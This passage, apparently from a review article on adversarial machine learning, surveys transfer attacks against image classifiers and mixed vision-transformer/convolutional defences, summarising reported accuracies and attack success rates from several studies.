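The 57% also looks too high for an attacker with all the training data. In the transfer tests by Mahmood and colleagues, adversarial examples made with a momentum attack on an ordinary ViT-B/32 left ViT-L/16 with 24.5% accuracy and the same BiT with 38.0%. Choosing randomly between the two models would give about 31%. The adaptive attacker could have trained a similar ViT-B/32, so its copy was probably a worse source of adversarial examples than an ordinary one.

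Pretraining made such copies much more effective for attacks. When the copies were trained on a tenth of the data, perturbations made with a pretrained ViT-B/32 cut ViT-L/16's accuracy to 53.0%, while those made with a ViT-B/32 without pretraining cut it only to 92.4%.

### Later mixed defences

Some of the same researchers later tested more elaborate combinations. Rathbun, Mahmood and colleagues (2022), in *Game Theoretic Mixed Experts for Combinational Adversarial Machine Learning*, adapted a defence called Trash is Treasure to use a BiT and a vision transformer. The defence first attacks each incoming image using one model, C_b, and then has a second model, C_a, label the result:

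$$y=C_a\big(\psi(x,C_b)\big)$$

Here ψ is the defence's own attack, and C_a has learned from images altered in this way.

Two standard attacks left the mixed version with 52% and 68.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10. A new attack tailored to the defence, which averages the gradient over the defence's random behaviour and adds momentum, left it with 8.6%. Mixing families gave no visible advantage against this attack, since a version built from two convolutional networks, VGG and ResNet, kept 26.2%. That version was, however, less accurate on unaltered images (76.6% against 90.1%).

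Rathbun and colleagues then treated the choice of defence as a game in which the defender picks at random among several defences, with probabilities chosen to maximize robustness against the strongest attack in a fixed list. They reported robustness gains of 37.3% on CIFAR-10 and 45.65% on Tiny ImageNet over single defences. Their mixtures could include adversarially trained models and random image transformations, so it is unclear how much of the gain comes from using a second family. The probabilities are also optimal only against the listed attacks.

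That list included joint attacks, one of which extends Auto-SAGA, a version of SAGA that also covers spiking networks. Rathbun and colleagues credit Auto-SAGA to *Attacking the Spike* (2022).

### Mixed sources against unseen models

SAGA uses the gradients of the models it attacks. Researchers have recently studied whether a perturbation optimized on some models from both families also fools others that the attacker has never seen.

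*Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention* (Zou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses four small source models, ViT-T, DeiT-T, ResNet-18 and Inception-v3. It takes one ImageNet image from each category and uses a budget of 8/255, half the usual limit. The attack, NAMEA, computes two gradients for each source it samples, one from the ordinary image and one from a copy in which random noise covers the regions that most influence that source. The second gradient is included so that the attack also alters regions that other models may rely on. The table gives average success rates in percent.

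| Attack on the four sources | Nine transformer-type targets | Eight convolutional targets |
|---|---|---|
| Plain ensemble, I-FGSM | 20.3 | 27.6 |
| Plain ensemble, momentum | 39.3 | 46.3 |
| Plain ensemble, momentum and input diversity | 50.0 | 63.5 |
| NAMEA, momentum | 58.7 | 63.2 |
| NAMEA, momentum and input diversity | 77.5 | 83.7 |

Targets from the two families are fooled at much closer rates here than in most single-source tests. With two sources from each family, the penalty for crossing between families should fall about equally on both groups of targets, so the remaining gap of 4 to 14 points is an estimate of how much harder transformers are to fool. The comparison with MLP-Mixer gave about 8 points for ViT-B/16. Both estimates are rough, and the 4 to 14 point range may include mistakes that the targets make without an attack.

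Mixed sources seem to help most against plain vision transformers. The plain momentum ensemble fooled ViT-B 34.0% of the time. With twice the budget, the ensemble of four convolutional networks in Wang and colleagues' 2026 benchmark did about as well against a vision transformer. The convolutional ensemble did much better on PiT (52.6% versus 24.9%), so the larger budget may matter more for transformers that resemble convolutional networks.

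Zou and colleagues based NAMEA on the idea that the two families rely on different parts of an image. Covering the regions that ResNet-18 relied on reduced the accuracy of convolutional networks by up to 30% and that of transformers by less than 10%. But transformers also tend to lose less accuracy under other kinds of image damage, so a second test should cover the regions a transformer relies on. NAMEA computes 32 gradients per step, while a plain ensemble of four sources needs four, so some of its advantage may come from extra computation.

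Adding more sources helps further. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, drew ensembles at random from a pool of 64 models that included both families. They ran targeted attacks with a budget of 8/255 on 100 images. Success on unseen models rose with the number of sources T:

$$\text{success rate}=a\log T+C$$

Each doubling of the ensemble therefore added about the same number of points. In one comparison, their strongest attack made an unseen Swin transformer output the chosen label, "car", 65% of the time, compared with 58% for ConvNeXt and 79% for ResNeXt-50. They did not compare mixed ensembles with single-family ensembles of the same size, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from mixing families and how much from using more models.

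They also found that the sources' gradients increasingly cancel as an ensemble grows. If T gradients are unrelated and equally large, following their average gives each model only 1/√T of the maximum effect, or an eighth for 64 models. Liu and colleagues therefore used a method that favours directions on which the gradients agree. *OmniPatch* (2026), which trains one adversarial patch against models that label every pixel, deals with the same conflict by rewarding agreement between the two families' gradients:

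$$L_{\text{align}}=-\cos\big(\nabla L^{\text{ViT}},\nabla L^{\text{CNN}}\big)$$

Using more source models also takes more time and memory, but an attacker can reduce both by using only some of the models at each step. *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want* (2025) describes an attack that draws on 20 convolutional networks, four at a time, and takes a fifth of the time and memory that using all 20 at every step would take.

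### Whether the black-box gains held

These later studies did not repeat the RayS or adaptive attacks on the original defence, but NAMEA's results suggest how a similar defence would fare. With input diversity, its examples fooled ViT-B 72.7% of the time and BiT-50 86.0%. A defence that chose between those two models at random would keep about 21% accuracy on ImageNet, at half the perturbation budget that Mahmood and colleagues allowed. The attacker would need only four public networks, without querying or knowing anything about either model.

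The original ImageNet defence used larger models, one of which takes 512-pixel images, and would probably resist better. Attacks without input diversity also do much less damage, and an ensemble attack of this kind would leave the ViT-B and BiT-50 defence with about 60% accuracy. The early gains therefore seem to depend on the attacker using noisy queries or a single source. An attacker with a few public models from each family can remove much of the protection.
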